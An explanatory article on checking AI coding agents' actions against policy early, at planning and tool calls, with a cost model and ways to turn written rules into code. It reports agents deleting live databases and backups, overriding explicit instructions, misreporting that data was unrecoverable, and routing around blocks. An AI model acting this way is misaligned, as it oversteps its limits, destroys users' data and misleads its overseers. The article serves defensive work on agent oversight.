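# Shift-left verification for AI agents: checking policy during planning and tool calls

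## Shift-left testing and the steps of an agent's work

Shift-left testing is the practice of moving tests and other checks earlier in software delivery. The name comes from viewing a project as a timeline that runs from left to right, from the first requirements to the working system. Testers adopted the idea first, followed by security teams. It now also applies to AI agents, which are language models that work towards a goal in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again. A coding agent may edit many files, run commands and call outside services before a person sees the change it proposes, so checking only the proposed change is too late to prevent many of the effects.

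### The delivery sequence

Most teams deliver software in roughly the same sequence. Someone writes down the requirements, and someone designs a change that meets them. A programmer writes the code and commits it, which records the edits in a version-control system such as Git. The programmer then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge those edits into the team's shared code. A continuous integration service automatically builds the software and runs its tests, and usually a colleague reads the proposal. After the merge, the team releases the new version and operates it while people depend on it.

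In the development process, left means towards the requirements and right means towards operation. A team that moves a security scan from the week before release to the pull request has shifted it left, and can shift it further by running it in the programmer's editor. A gate is a check that can stop an action before it takes effect. The merge gate consists of the tests, scans and reviews that a change must pass before it enters the shared code.

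The names of the stages vary. *DevSecOps Practices*, a draft guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released for comment in September 2026, calls them Plan, Develop, Build, Test, Release, Deploy and Operate. The guide places control gates throughout the process, and evidence from a failed gate goes back to the planning stage. Under the guide, programmers also run code analysers and ask for peer review before they commit code.

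### What Smith proposed

Larry Smith, an engineer who had tested the Tru64 UNIX operating system at Digital and Compaq, coined the name in *Shift-Left Testing* (2001), an article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's Journal. The article is mostly about how developers and testers work together. Developers at the time worked towards a "base level", a milestone build that they handed to a separate quality assurance (QA) department. The testers had to wait if the build was late, and their bug reports often went to a manager through the system meant for customer complaints.

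Smith proposed joining the two functions at a lower level of management. Each task would get a named tester when it got its developers. The tester would still report to QA but would otherwise work as a member of the development team and attend its meetings. This arrangement led to earlier testing. Smith tried it on a new login system, writing the test specification while the developers wrote the functional specification, and coding the tests while they coded the software.

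One detail about testing the login system carries over well to agents. The test had to establish that the new code had run, which a successful login did not prove. Smith added one line to the specification asking for certain messages in a system log, and the developers built them in with almost no extra work. Later in the project, the same request would probably have been impractical. A check can only examine what a system exposes, and the easiest time to ask developers to expose more is before they build the system.

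Smith reports that each base level got about ten times as much testing, and that most needed at least 75 percent less hardware QA. These figures come from one engineer's account of one project, with no comparison team. The method also had a known limitation. A patch from an unrelated group could break a hardware configuration that Smith had skipped, so the full test run stayed in place before important builds. Smith also believes that developers are poor at finding bugs and ought to be. Within months, a reader objected in Dr. Dobb's Journal's *Letters* (2001) that good testing takes some of the same skills as good development, including abstract reasoning.

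### Security, and policy as code

By 2020 the phrase had reached official security guidance. NIST (2020) used "shifting left" to mean dealing with security earlier in the life cycle, which it said generally takes less effort and money for the same level of protection. That claim about cost needs its own evidence. In the draft revision, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025) keep the principle and also observe that a team can address most aspects of security several times in one cycle, which means an early check need not replace a late one.

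In practice, shifting left disappointed some of its promoters. GitHub's *AppSec is harder than you think. Here’s how AI can help* (2024) complained that it had been "more about shifting the burden rather than the ability", because developers were given security tools that interrupted their work and that they lacked the expertise to run. GitHub was promoting its own AI features, but the practice it described does differ from Smith's. Smith had moved a skilled tester into the team, while security departments often gave developers the tools and kept the specialists themselves.

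Policy checks also shifted left. A policy is a set of rules about which actions are allowed, forbidden, required or subject to approval, and for a long time most policies were documents that people had to remember. On September 19, 2017, HashiCorp (2017), a maker of cloud infrastructure software, released Sentinel, a system for writing these rules as short programs that a team can keep in version control, review and test like any other code. HashiCorp built Sentinel into Terraform, its tool for creating servers and networks from text files. Terraform produces a plan of the changes it will make, Sentinel checks the plan, and Terraform applies the changes only if they pass. One sample rule rejects any plan in which a resource lacks a tag. Whoever writes a rule also chooses whether a violation brings a warning, a refusal that someone with sufficient permissions can override, or an outright refusal.

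That order of plan, check and act is the closest precedent for the checks now used on agents. But an agent's plan is often a few sentences of prose, which the agent may not follow, while Terraform's plan is a data structure listing the changes it will carry out.

### One task, from request to pull request

In the delivery sequence, everything a coding agent does before it commits belongs to one stage, writing code. Moving a check further left means dividing that stage into smaller steps, such as planning and tool calls.

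By itself, the model only produces text. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the word harness for the software layer around the model, which supplies the tools, the memory, the permission limits and the loop. The model acts by issuing a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function, such as a shell command or a file edit, with given arguments. The harness carries out the call and returns the result.

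Suppose a developer maintains a small web service that holds a bookshop's catalogue, and asks a coding agent to add a search endpoint, an address to which other programs can send a word and get back the matching titles. The team has four rules:

- The agent needs approval before it changes the structure of the database.
- It must read a file before editing it.
- It must run the tests after its last edit.
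- No database query may paste in text from a user, because an attacker could then slip in commands.

An agent's work begins with instructions and context. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this step for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on a programmer's own machine. The harness assembles a prompt from the model's standing instructions, the definitions of the available tools, a description of what the agent may write to and when it must ask for permission, any instructions from the user's own files, and the current folder, then adds the developer's request at the end.

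The model may then state a plan: read the file that defines the existing addresses, add the new one, write the query, add a test, and run the tests. Codex has a tool for stating plans, so the harness can receive the plan as a tool call that a program can inspect.

The agent's first action is then a tool call to read a file. The harness runs the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The model requests another call, perhaps an edit, and the cycle repeats. An agent could make hundreds of calls for one request, as Bolin notes. The cycle ends when the model produces a message instead of a tool call, for example that it has added the search endpoint. The harness Bolin describes then ends the turn and returns control to the developer, whether or not the endpoint works. The agent or the developer commits the edits and opens a pull request, and the ordinary delivery sequence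 resumes.

A check can run at each of these steps:

| Point | Example from the search task | What the check comes too late for |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first model call | Confirm that the file with the team's rules is present and unaltered, and that the agent has no password for the live database | Nothing the agent does |
| After the plan, before the first action | Reject a plan that alters a database table or leaves out the tests | Anything the agent did while preparing the plan |
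| Before each tool call | Stop a command that adds a column to a table | The effects of earlier calls |
| After each tool call | Scan the edited file for a query that pastes in the user's text | The effects of that call |
| At completion | Send the agent back if it has not run the tests since its last edit | All effects of the session so far |
| At commit | Look for passwords among the recorded edits | The same, though the edits may still be on one machine |
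| At the pull request | Run the full test suite and have a colleague read the change | Everything except the merge and what follows it |

The checks before and after a tool call usually run through a hook, a point in the harness where the user's own program starts automatically. It is easy to overestimate how many tools a safeguard covers. Codex, for example, runs its own shell tool in a sandbox that restricts access to files and the network, but Bolin points out that tools from outside servers do not run in that sandbox and have to enforce their own limits.

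The four rules also need different kinds of checks. A program may need only the proposed command to stop a change to the database's structure. The rule about reading before editing is history-dependent, because whether an edit is allowed depends on what the agent did earlier in the session. The rule about running the tests after the last edit is an obligation, a rule that requires a later action, so no program can find it broken until the agent tries to finish. The rule about queries concerns the text of the code, so it can be checked with static analysis, which examines code for defects without running it.

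All four can be deterministic checks, which always give the same verdict for the same input and use no model. It is harder to write a program that checks whether the new endpoint does what the developer intended, so a team may use a model-based check, whose verdict comes from a language model or another learned classifier. Either kind of check can cause a false block, which means it stops an action that the policy, correctly read, allows. For example, a gate that stops every command containing the word "table" will also stop a harmless command that lists the tables.

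### The delivered code and the effects along the way

The checks in the table protect both the code that the agent delivers and everything its actions affect before delivery, including files, databases, accounts and other people's services. A pull request shows the code but very little of what else the agent affected.

Suppose the agent wants realistic titles for testing the search. It finds the password for the live database in a configuration file and runs its test against that database, and the test ends by clearing the table. The pull request still contains a few dozen correct lines, and every test passes.

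Something close to this happened in 2026 to PocketOS, a company that handles reservations for car-rental businesses. According to news reports gathered by the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the company's production database and its volume-level backups with a single call, in nine seconds. Abdelwahab, writing for the cloud host Railway, explains that the agent found a long-lived access token on disk and sent the deletion directly to Railway's API, which carried it out at once. Railway's dashboard had a 48-hour delay for the same action. Railway recovered the data and has since added the same delay to the API. This change makes the deletion reversible within the service itself, outside both the agent and the merge gate.

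A local accident can even destroy the material that a merge gate would examine. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* relays a developer's account, first posted on Reddit, of an agent that was told to work on copies and leave the originals alone. While clearing out a test folder, it followed 614 shortcuts into the live files and deleted 48,218 files. The deletion also destroyed Git's stored copies and history.

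This kind of harm can be mundane and go unnoticed. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied a customer-service agent on simulated airline tasks. The agent's tools would carry out any well-formed request, including a cancellation that the airline's policy forbade. In 78 percent of the failures observed with an inexpensive model, the database ended up wrong and no tool had reported an error.

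Controlling an agent's actions does not ensure that the code it writes is safe. A gate that checks only permissions will let through an edit that adds an unsafe query to the search endpoint, because the edit is an allowed action on an allowed file. In its security advice, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends human approval for irreversible actions. It treats the unsafe defaults that agents write into code, such as unencrypted storage or overly broad access rights, as a separate risk with its own controls.

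Testing the agent itself before release can also be called shift-left, since it happens early. It tests the model and harness as a product. Fu and colleagues describe evaluation harnesses that run an agent through a repeatable set of tasks, including hostile ones, so that a team can compare versions. In one study, Reddy and colleagues tested their airline agent by running it through 50 benchmark tasks, five times each, and checked its work by putting gates in front of its tool calls. The benchmark estimates how often the agent breaks the rules, but it cannot identify which run in service is breaking one. An operator whose agent runs once per customer also has no second attempt to compare that run with.

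### The claim that security must move "into the agent"

Some in the security industry think the timeline is no longer useful. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* reports a June 2026 talk at the trade conference of the same name by Boaz Barzel, field chief technology officer of Ox Security. Barzel argued that application security grew up around monthly releases with a penetration test at the end, while agents now make hundreds of code changes a day. Because testing can't shift any further left, he said, "we have to shift into the agent."

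OX Security sells products for this purpose, and the figures in the talk, such as cutting the time to fix a vulnerability from weeks to hours, were aims. The company's *Shift Down, Not Just Left* is milder, describing the change as an extension of shift-left discipline, not a replacement. Anderson (2026) makes a similar argument in *The Agentic SDLC*, on the technology blog of GEICO, an insurer that buys such tools. He argues that security processes built on gates cannot keep pace with agents and that controls should run continuously inside their work. NIST has moved more slowly. Its September draft covers AI that a person directs, with people reviewing all of the output, and leaves agents that carry out many steps alone to a later phase.

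The phrase "into the agent" is also less precise than it sounds. Barzel counts an agent's tools and execution among the places open to attack, but much of what the talk proposed runs at the commit or the merge, with security agents attacking every commit and automatic checks on every merged change. Those could catch an unsafe query in the search endpoint, but they would run too late if the agent had already cleared the catalogue table.

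## Deciding how early a check should run

The usual argument for checking early is that a mistake takes more effort to fix the longer it stays in the software. CNCF, the foundation behind the Kubernetes system for running software across many machines, makes this argument in its guidance on policy checks. It claims, without giving figures, that a violation found in code review takes far less effort to fix than one found when the software reaches the live cluster, because by then the developer has moved on to other work.

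The existing figures on ordinary defects are weaker evidence for early checks than most developers believe. Agents create additional problems that the older studies did not measure, and these problems justify some early checks much better than others.

### The study of 171 projects

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) tested the claim on 171 software projects that ran between 2006 and 2014. They believed this was the largest study of the question. All the teams used the Team Software Process, a method from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Developers using it log their working time in minutes and record every defect that escapes the phase where it arose, along with the phases in which it was introduced and removed. The full database held 47,376 defect records, and the researchers left out projects with fewer than 30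 defects.

To estimate how long a fix took, they divided the time a team spent on a review, inspection or test by the number of defects found, so the figure includes the time to find a defect as well as repair it. They then grouped the defects by origin and compared the times for each later phase. They counted two phases as different only if the difference was statistically significant at 99 percent confidence and was not small.

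The median times, in minutes per defect, were close together:

| Phase in which the team removed the defect | Defects from requirements | Defects from coding |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 | – |
| Code inspection | 13 | 10 |
| Unit test | 10 | 12 |
| Integration test | 33 | 14 |
| System test | 24 | 13 |
| Acceptance test | – | 16 |

The only statistically significant rise was for planning mistakes, which took 24 minutes each to fix when a unit test found them, against 8 minutes in a requirements review. At the 90th percentile of fix time, a requirements defect took 42 minutes in requirements review and 126 in system test. That threefold rise is well below the tenfold to hundredfold rise in the textbook curve. The researchers concluded that late fixes did not take consistently or substantially more effort.

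This evidence is limited because the sample contains nothing from after delivery, where the traditional claim is strongest. Menzies and colleagues answer that the older studies also reported steep rises before delivery, which should have shown up in this sample. They did not consider how severe each defect was, and about a quarter of the fixes were to documentation. The projects were mostly small, with a median team of six people and a median length of 61 days. The times also varied so much within each group that they could hide a modest effect.

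The Team Software Process may be the biggest complication. Its teams review their own work and then each other's, and they removed 44 percent of their defects before coding began. Perhaps that discipline prevents the late, hard-to-fix problems found elsewhere. The paper discloses that two of its four authors worked for the institute that developed the method. It therefore claims only that the effect may still occur in very large or badly run projects, and that nobody should assume it everywhere.

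### Where the famous curve came from

The curve in most textbooks goes back to Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), which used data from large systems of the 1970s at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies. Menzies and colleagues followed the citations and found that nearly all of them led to that book or to Boehm's related work. They identified nine sources based on real project data, several of which never published the data. One later table cited nine "studies" of the cost of errors, but only Boehm's book used actual project data, and several of the others were invented examples. Boehm had also reported in 1980 that the curve was flatter for small projects, which popular versions tend to leave out.

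In another popular set of ratios, an error costs 1 unit to fix during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. Writers often credit these ratios to a study by the IBM Systems Sciences Institute, which was a training programme for IBM's staff. Laurent Bossavit, who wrote a book on poorly supported beliefs in software engineering, traced the reference in *Rubric* to course notes from 1981. If the ratios were ever based on project data, that data is at least as old as the notes.

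In *Diseased disciplines*, Bossavit examined a chart that many authors attribute to a 1999 presentation by Robert Grady. Grady's own chart covers defects found after release and shows that they cost more the earlier they were introduced. Those who cite it print a different chart, in which a requirements defect costs more the later it is found. Grady had also admitted, in a 1989 article that probably describes the same study, that the fix times were averages borrowed from elsewhere.

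The newsletter Computer Things (2021) accepts that the IBM study does not exist but still concludes, tentatively, that some bugs cost more to fix when they are found late. It cites research by Dewayne Perry in which the bugs that took six days or longer to fix were things like features interfering with each other and poor performance across a whole system, which are mostly design problems. A reader of Bossavit's post argued similarly that a bad decision about how to divide up a program gets more expensive to fix as other code comes to depend on it, while a slip inside one small function does not. The same reader pointed out that the bugs that go unnoticed longest tend to be in complicated code. Those bugs would be hard to fix at any time, so bugs found later could cost more to fix even if the delay itself added nothing to the cost.

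Shrikanth, Nichols and colleagues (2020) report in *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* that, of ten papers that tested the effect, five supported it and five did not. Some of the same researchers worked on the 171-project study, so this count is not an independent check. But the 171-project study has changed the mind of at least one teacher, Wilson, who reviewed it in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2021). He had taught the curve for more than twenty years and found it in all four of the undergraduate textbooks he still owned.

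### When developers act on a warning

There is better evidence for a different benefit of early checks, that people are more likely to act on the results. This evidence comes from two large companies and predates coding agents.

*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) describes how Facebook introduced Infer, a static analysis tool. At first Infer ran once a night over the whole Android codebase. Its team picked out 20 to 30 of the resulting issues and assigned them to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them, but almost nobody did. The team then ran the same analysis, with the same rate of false alarms, on each change during code review and posted the results as comments. Developers fixed over 70 percent of the issues reported this way.

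Facebook's developers said that a report about old code forces them to switch from one problem to another, whereas during code review they are already thinking about the code. They also said that a comment on a new change usually reaches the person who caused the problem. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) reports that warnings raised after a change lands go into a task system where one engineer can easily have hundreds of items waiting.

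This was not a controlled experiment, and more than the timing changed. The nightly run listed problems of any age, while the review comments normally covered only those the new change had introduced. Developers may care more about new problems than about code that has worked well enough for years.

Google had similar trouble with FindBugs, a tool that looks for error-prone patterns in Java. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) reports that a dashboard of nightly results got little use. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings from the backlog and fixed 640 of them, or 16 percent. Google later surveyed developers who had seen a problem as a compiler error and others who had received a patch for the same kind of problem in checked-in code. The first group called 74 percent of the issues real problems, compared with 21 percent for the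 second. Google's explanation is that tests and reviews have usually caught the serious cases by the time code is checked in. The compiler errors were about worse bugs, on average, and the compiler caught them with less effort than tests or reviews would have taken.

Google's first attempt to make FindBugs warnings useful by moving them into code review ended in 2011, partly because developers had lost confidence in the results. Google later set stricter standards for checks that run earlier. It counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no positive action on it, even when the tool was technically right. Up to 10 percent of the warnings shown in code review may be effective false positives, but compiler checks, which stop the build, should produce none.

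### What changes when an agent does the work

Menzies and colleagues measured developers' working time, but an agent's mistake can also delete data. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reported that a coding agent sold by the company Replit had deleted a live database in July 2025 during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. When questioned, the agent produced messages admitting that it had run unauthorised commands and breached explicit instructions, but such messages are poor evidence of what went wrong. The agent had also told the database's owner, Jason Lemkin, that the data was beyond recovery, but Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and got it back, as the blogger Jack Vanlightly recounts.

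A merge gate would have come too late here, as it would have for the bookshop's cleared table. According to Fortune, the safeguards that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced afterwards included a planning-only mode and automatic separation of development and production databases, which takes effect before the agent's first step. Masad also promised better rollback, which doesn't change when any check runs but makes a mistake found late easier to undo.

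The deletion at PocketOS in April 2026 did more damage outside the company. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that car-rental businesses using its software lost reservations, and some could not find records for people who had arrived to collect a car. The deletion also destroyed the backups because they were on the same volume as the live data, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Counting developer minutes per defect would leave out almost all of this damage.

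Agents can also build on an early error very quickly. Suppose the agent adding search to the bookshop's catalogue wrongly assumes that every book has a single author. It writes the query, the results format and a set of tests based on that assumption, and all the tests pass. An agent can do in one session what might take weeks on a human project. But it can also redo the work, and while the files are uncommitted, this may take little more than computing time. Catching the mistake late matters much more once other people's code or data depends on it.

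In long sessions, tool results also gradually fill the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a review of research on coding agents, cites a benchmark of very long tasks in which the average run used 27.2 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Harnesses often compress or drop older material in runs like these. A warning straight after an edit reaches the model while the file and the reason for the edit are still in the prompt. At the pull request, the same warning may go to a new session that has to read everything again. This is somewhat like the mental switch that Facebook's developers complained about, although the 70 percent fix rate describes human developers and may not carry over to models.

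The number of changes also matters. Bhati reports a 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the code-hosting site. They estimated that autonomous agents, together with the AI tools that came before them, had raised commits by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. Review probably accounts for part of the gap, though integration, release schedules and a lack of demand for more releases may also contribute. Bhati notes that an author at Google already spends about 60 minutes of active work on the average change between sending it for review and submitting it.

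Bhati proposes that teams track a "verification tax", the cost of automated tests, review, security checks and rework divided by the cost of generating the changes. As code gets cheaper to generate, the ratio rises even if each review costs the same. A low ratio isn't necessarily good, since a team can get one by skipping tests. The main consequence for timing is that a full review queue makes late discovery more expensive and less certain. A program that removes routine violations before the pull request frees some of the reviewers' attention for problems only they can find.

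### Less information, many more runs

Early checks have less information to work with. According to CNCF's guidance, checks that run in a reviewer's browser cannot compare a proposed setting with what is already running in the cluster, and people can bypass them. The check at the cluster's boundary runs last and gives the strongest guarantee.

Unfinished code is even harder to judge. Google found that a compiler check for unreachable code would hinder developers who had temporarily disabled a few lines while debugging. The same warning was useful in code review, because by then the author meant the code to be finished. Agents also produce code in intermediate states. If the bookshop's agent adds a call to a search function before writing the function, a check after the first edit will report an error that the second edit fixes.

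Early checks also run far more often. Infer took about 15 minutes on an average change at Facebook, which was acceptable once per code review. Running it after each of 200 edits would add 50 hours to a session. False blocks also add up. A merge gate that wrongly stops 2 percent of changes will annoy a developer about once in 50 pull requests. If a check with the same error rate runs before every tool call, a session with 200 policy-compliant calls will have about four false blocks on average. If the errors are independent, 98 percent of such sessions will have at least one. Google's stricter standard for compiler checks makes sense for the same reason.

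### A rule for deciding

A simple comparison of costs brings these considerations together. Suppose a team already has a late check and is thinking of adding an earlier one. It needs estimates of:

- **p**, the share of actions that break the rule
- **r**, the share of those violations that the early check would catch
- **L** and **E**, the average cost of dealing with a violation late and early
- **c**, the cost of running the early check once
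- **f**, the share of allowed actions that it would block by mistake
- **B**, the cost of one false block

Without the early check, violations cost an average of p·L per action. With it, the share r of them cost E instead of L, which saves p·r·(L − E). In return the team pays c for every action, plus B for each allowed action that the check stops, which averages (1 − p)·f·B. The early check is worth adding when

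p·r·(L − E) > c + (1 − p)·f·B

In this example with hypothetical numbers, an agent makes 1,000 tool calls, and 1 percent of them break a rule. The check catches 90 percent of those violations, and an early repair takes 2 minutes. The check also wrongly blocks 2 percent of allowed calls, and each false block adds 3 minutes. Each run of the check takes 0.01 minutes.

There are then ten violations, and the check catches nine. If a late repair takes 60 minutes, each catch saves 58, or 522 minutes in total. Running the check takes 10 minutes and handling about 20 false blocks takes another 59, so the team uses roughly 69 minutes to save 522. If a late repair takes only 5 minutes, the nine catches save 27 minutes, which is less time than the check takes up. With these inputs, the check breaks even when a late repair takes just under 10 minutes.

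Some variations show which estimates matter most:

| Case, per 1,000 calls | Saved (minutes) | Spent (minutes) | Worth adding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late repair takes 60 minutes | 522 | 69 | Yes |
| Late repair takes 5 minutes | 27 | 69 | No |
| The same, but with false blocks cut to 0.5 percent | 27 | 25 | Barely |
| Early repair takes 10 minutes and late repair 16 | 54 | 69 | No |
| One violation in 100,000 calls, with a late cost of 10,000 minutes | 90 | 70 | Yes |

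The fourth case uses the median times that Menzies and colleagues found for coding defects in code review and in acceptance testing. Because the gap between those times is small, the answer depends on how often violations happen, and a rate of 2 percent would reverse it. The last case resembles a deleted database. The violation is extremely rare, but 10,000 minutes is about four weeks of one person's work, so preventing it even occasionally justifies many false blocks.

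L has to be an average that includes disasters. A team that estimates it from a typical bad call will leave out the losses that matter most. Even with a correct average, a small company that could not survive a disaster may reasonably run a check that fails the test. Adding up minutes also treats an agent's waiting time as equal to a developer's, which it rarely is. An agent might resolve a false block alone in seconds, but a block that waits overnight for a person takes far longer than 3 minutes.

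The catch rate is easy to overestimate because a blocked agent may reach the same result with a different command. If several checks are in place, L is the cost of catching the violation at the next check that would detect it, which may run only a few minutes later.

For the bookshop, the rule about changing the database's structure is the easiest to schedule. Finding a violation late could set the team back days, and a program can inspect a command in milliseconds, so the check should run before the tool call. An unsafe query in an uncommitted file is less urgent because it has not yet exposed anyone's data, and fixing it after ten more edits will probably take about as long as fixing it now. The team can let the agent finish a group of edits and then scan them together, as long as the scan happens before the code goes anywhere else.

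## Turning written rules into checks a program can run

To turn a rule such as "the agent needs approval before it changes the structure of the database" into a check a program can run, someone has to decide which commands change the structure, what counts as approval, and where the program can find out whether the developer gave it. A human reviewer settles these questions case by case, often without noticing them, but whoever writes the check has to settle them in advance.

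The work usually goes in this order:

1. Collect the rules, including any that exist only in review comments or in people's heads, and record where each one came from.
2. Split each rule into atomic conditions, which are simply true or false for a proposed action.
3. Name the facts that decide each condition, and the place where a program can get them.
4. Write the check.
5. Run it on cases that the rule allows and on cases that it forbids.
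6. Have a person who knows what the rule is for compare the check with the original text.

### A rule about new dependencies

Suppose the bookshop's team adds a fifth rule: "New dependencies must be pinned, have an approved licence, have no known serious vulnerability, and be necessary." A dependency is a package of other people's code that a program needs in order to run. The agent adding the search endpoint might use one to match misspelled titles.

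The sentence splits easily into four conditions, but they depend on very different facts:

| Condition | Where the facts are | Predicate (a test that returns true or false) |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned | The agent's edit to the project's list of dependencies | The version is one exact number, such as 2.4.1, and not a range such as "2.4 or later" |
| Approved licence | The package registry, and a list that the team keeps | The package's licence is on the list |
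| No known serious vulnerability | A public database of vulnerabilities | No vulnerability in that version scores 7.0 or more |
| Necessary | The task, the existing code and the alternatives | None |

A score of 7.0 is the start of the "High" band on CVSS, the usual scale for vulnerability severity. The written rule only uses the word "serious", so the team has to choose the number and record the choice.

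In Rego, a language for writing policies, the three predicates look like this:

```rego
package dependencies

default allow := false

allow if {
    regex.match(`^[0-9]+(\.[0-9]+)+$`, input.version)
    input.licence in data.approved_licences
    serious := [v | some v in input.vulnerabilities; v.score >= 7.0]
    count(serious) == 0
}
```

Here `input` holds the facts about the proposed package and `data` holds the team's list. `allow` stays false unless every line in the braces succeeds.

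If the vulnerability database is down and the harness leaves out the vulnerabilities field, this check passes the package because the list of serious vulnerabilities comes out empty. A missing licence, however, blocks the package. Adding the line `is_array(input.vulnerabilities)` makes the check refuse a package that has no scan result. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes the same asymmetry in a system that compiles policy documents into checks on tool calls. When a fact is missing, a rule that forbids a call under some condition lets the call through, while a rule that requires a condition blocks it. The compiler therefore favours requirements for confirmation and authorisation.

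The test cases should include a version range and a package with a vulnerability scored 9.8, both of which the check must block. They should also include packages that the rule allows, because only these can reveal when the check wrongly blocks something. For example, a package might list its licence as "MIT OR Apache-2.0", which lets the user choose either one. If the team approves of both, the rule allows the package, but the check blocks it because that exact string is not on the list. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) counts a model-written policy as correct only if it compiles, satisfies a style checker, and passes tests of both allowed and blocked cases.

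Most packages depend on other packages, so the team has to decide whether "new dependencies" includes those too. If it does, the check needs the full list that the package manager works out, and it should run before the installation, because installing a package can run scripts that came with it.

Whether a package is necessary depends on what the developer wants from the search, whether the database can already tolerate misspellings, and whether twenty lines of the team's own code would be easier to maintain than somebody else's library. Two competent reviewers could disagree, and a program can't look the answer up. It can check whether any file imports the package or whether the project already has a similar one, but an unnecessary package will usually pass the import check because the agent added it in order to use it.

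A person or a model has to check this condition. The team can ask the agent to give its reason when it proposes the package, then ask the reviewer or the model a narrow question and provide the list of existing dependencies. It makes sense to ask only about packages that have met the other three conditions.

### Five classes of rule

What a condition depends on determines how early a check can run and whether it needs a model:

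| What decides the verdict | Example | Earliest reliable check | Is a deterministic check enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The call's arguments | Pin every new dependency | Before the tool call, or at the plan if it gives the exact call | Yes |
| The current state | Add no package with a serious known vulnerability | Just before the tool call | Yes, if a program can look up the state |
| The session's history | Read a file before editing it | Before the tool call | Yes, if the harness keeps a log |
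| A judgement of meaning | Add only necessary dependencies | When the agent states the action and its reason, often in the plan | No |
| A required later action | Run the tests after the last edit | At completion, or at an earlier deadline that the rule sets | Yes, for whether the action happened |

Sorting conditions works best after splitting the rules, because one rule can contain conditions of several classes. In the rule about database changes, the command's text shows whether it alters a table, and the session history shows whether the developer approved the change.

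Checks on current state can go out of date. A package that was clean when the agent planned its work may have a published vulnerability by the time of the merge, so the team should look it up again then. A check on history is reliable only if its log is. The NOMOS gate takes facts from tool results and the user's own messages, and ignores the agent's statements. If an agent reads "the user has approved this transfer" on a web page and repeats it, the gate does not count the agent's statement as approval.

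A team can sometimes replace a judgement with a lookup by changing the rule. If the team keeps a list of packages that anyone may use, whether a package is necessary has to be judged only when it is not on the list. Someone has to maintain the list, and it will include packages that a particular task does not need.

If a rule sets an obligation, such as running tests after an edit, a check before each tool call can record that an edit has happened and a test run is due, but a later check has to act on that record. *Governance by Construction*, a conference demonstration set in healthcare, applies its policies at five points: before planning, in the standing instructions, at the tool call, at human approval, and at the final output. Unlike the other four, the standing instructions only guide the model and can't block anything.

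### Ordinary code, policy languages and logic programs

The obvious way to write a check is in ordinary code. A Python function can call any lookup service, and the team already knows how to write and test one. But it is hard to prove anything about a large set of such functions, for example that no two contradict each other.

Policy languages offer less of that freedom. Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a program that other programs query to find out what is allowed. It works with Kubernetes and Terraform, among others. Cedar, from AWS, has "permit" and "forbid" statements about who may do what to which resource. It refuses any request that no statement permits, and a matching "forbid" always overrides a "permit". Cedar is deliberately small, so an analyser can find statements that conflict or can never apply. Both languages evaluate one request at a time, so the harness has to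 supply any history as data.

These languages also take time to learn. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) points out that the analysts, auditors and managers who understand a rule best usually express it in ordinary language and may lack the expertise to write it in Rego or Cedar.

Logic programs suit rules about combinations of events. The author lists facts and writes rules of the form "this follows if all of these hold", and a solver works out the consequences. This rule, in the notation of answer set programming, blocks a call that sends data out after an earlier call has read customer records:

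```
deny(C) :- sends_data_out(C), earlier(R, C), reads_customer_records(R).
```

FORGE, another system for controlling agents, writes its history rules in a related language called Datalog.

The choice of language may matter less than the content of the rules. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) implemented one policy as an answer set program, as ordinary Python, and as a prompt to an open-weight model. All three received the same structured facts about each tool and task and judged 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and 8 with a sequence of calls. In one sequence, a harmless database tool read some records, and then a harmless project-management tool posted an update to an outside service.

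All three versions scored 20 out of 20. Ravindran and Deochake warn against reading much into the score, because the scenario set is small and "co-designed with the policy rules". The perfect score shows that each version implements the policy its authors intended, but it is weak evidence of how the policy would handle a workflow they had not thought of.

When they removed the rules about combinations from the Python version, it still judged each individual call correctly but allowed four sequences it should have blocked, and scored 80 percent. Also removing some exceptions and other rules lowered its score to 60 percent. The model scored 75 percent when its prompt kept all the facts but left out the explicit rules. The three versions do differ in how much computation they need, since the model used about 2,700 input tokens per verdict while the solver's time was negligible.

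Ravindran and Deochake also note that "determinism is not the same as correctness". They recommend scenarios written by someone who did not write the rules, and mutation tests, which introduce small faults into the rules to see whether the test cases catch them.

### Guards compiled from a policy document

Writing checks by hand is slow for a company with a long policy, so several groups have had a model write them. In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (2025), Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues at IBM describe a system they built that compiles a policy document into Python functions called guards. Each guard runs just before the tool it protects.

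The system first assigns passages of the policy to tools. Under one airline passage, customers can cancel within 24 hours of booking or if the airline cancelled the flight. Otherwise, economy tickets need travel insurance. The customer must also confirm first. The model splits this passage into separate rules for the cancellation tool, with particular attention to conditions joined by "or". It then makes further passes to look for missed rules and merge duplicates.

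The model then determines whether a guard could check each rule before the call. A guard can use the call's arguments, the conversation so far, and read-only lookups such as the number of seats left on a flight. If these are not enough, the system sets the rule aside with an explanation for a human expert. For the remaining rules, the model writes examples of compliance and violation. An expert can review everything in an interface that highlights the parts of the document no rule covers.

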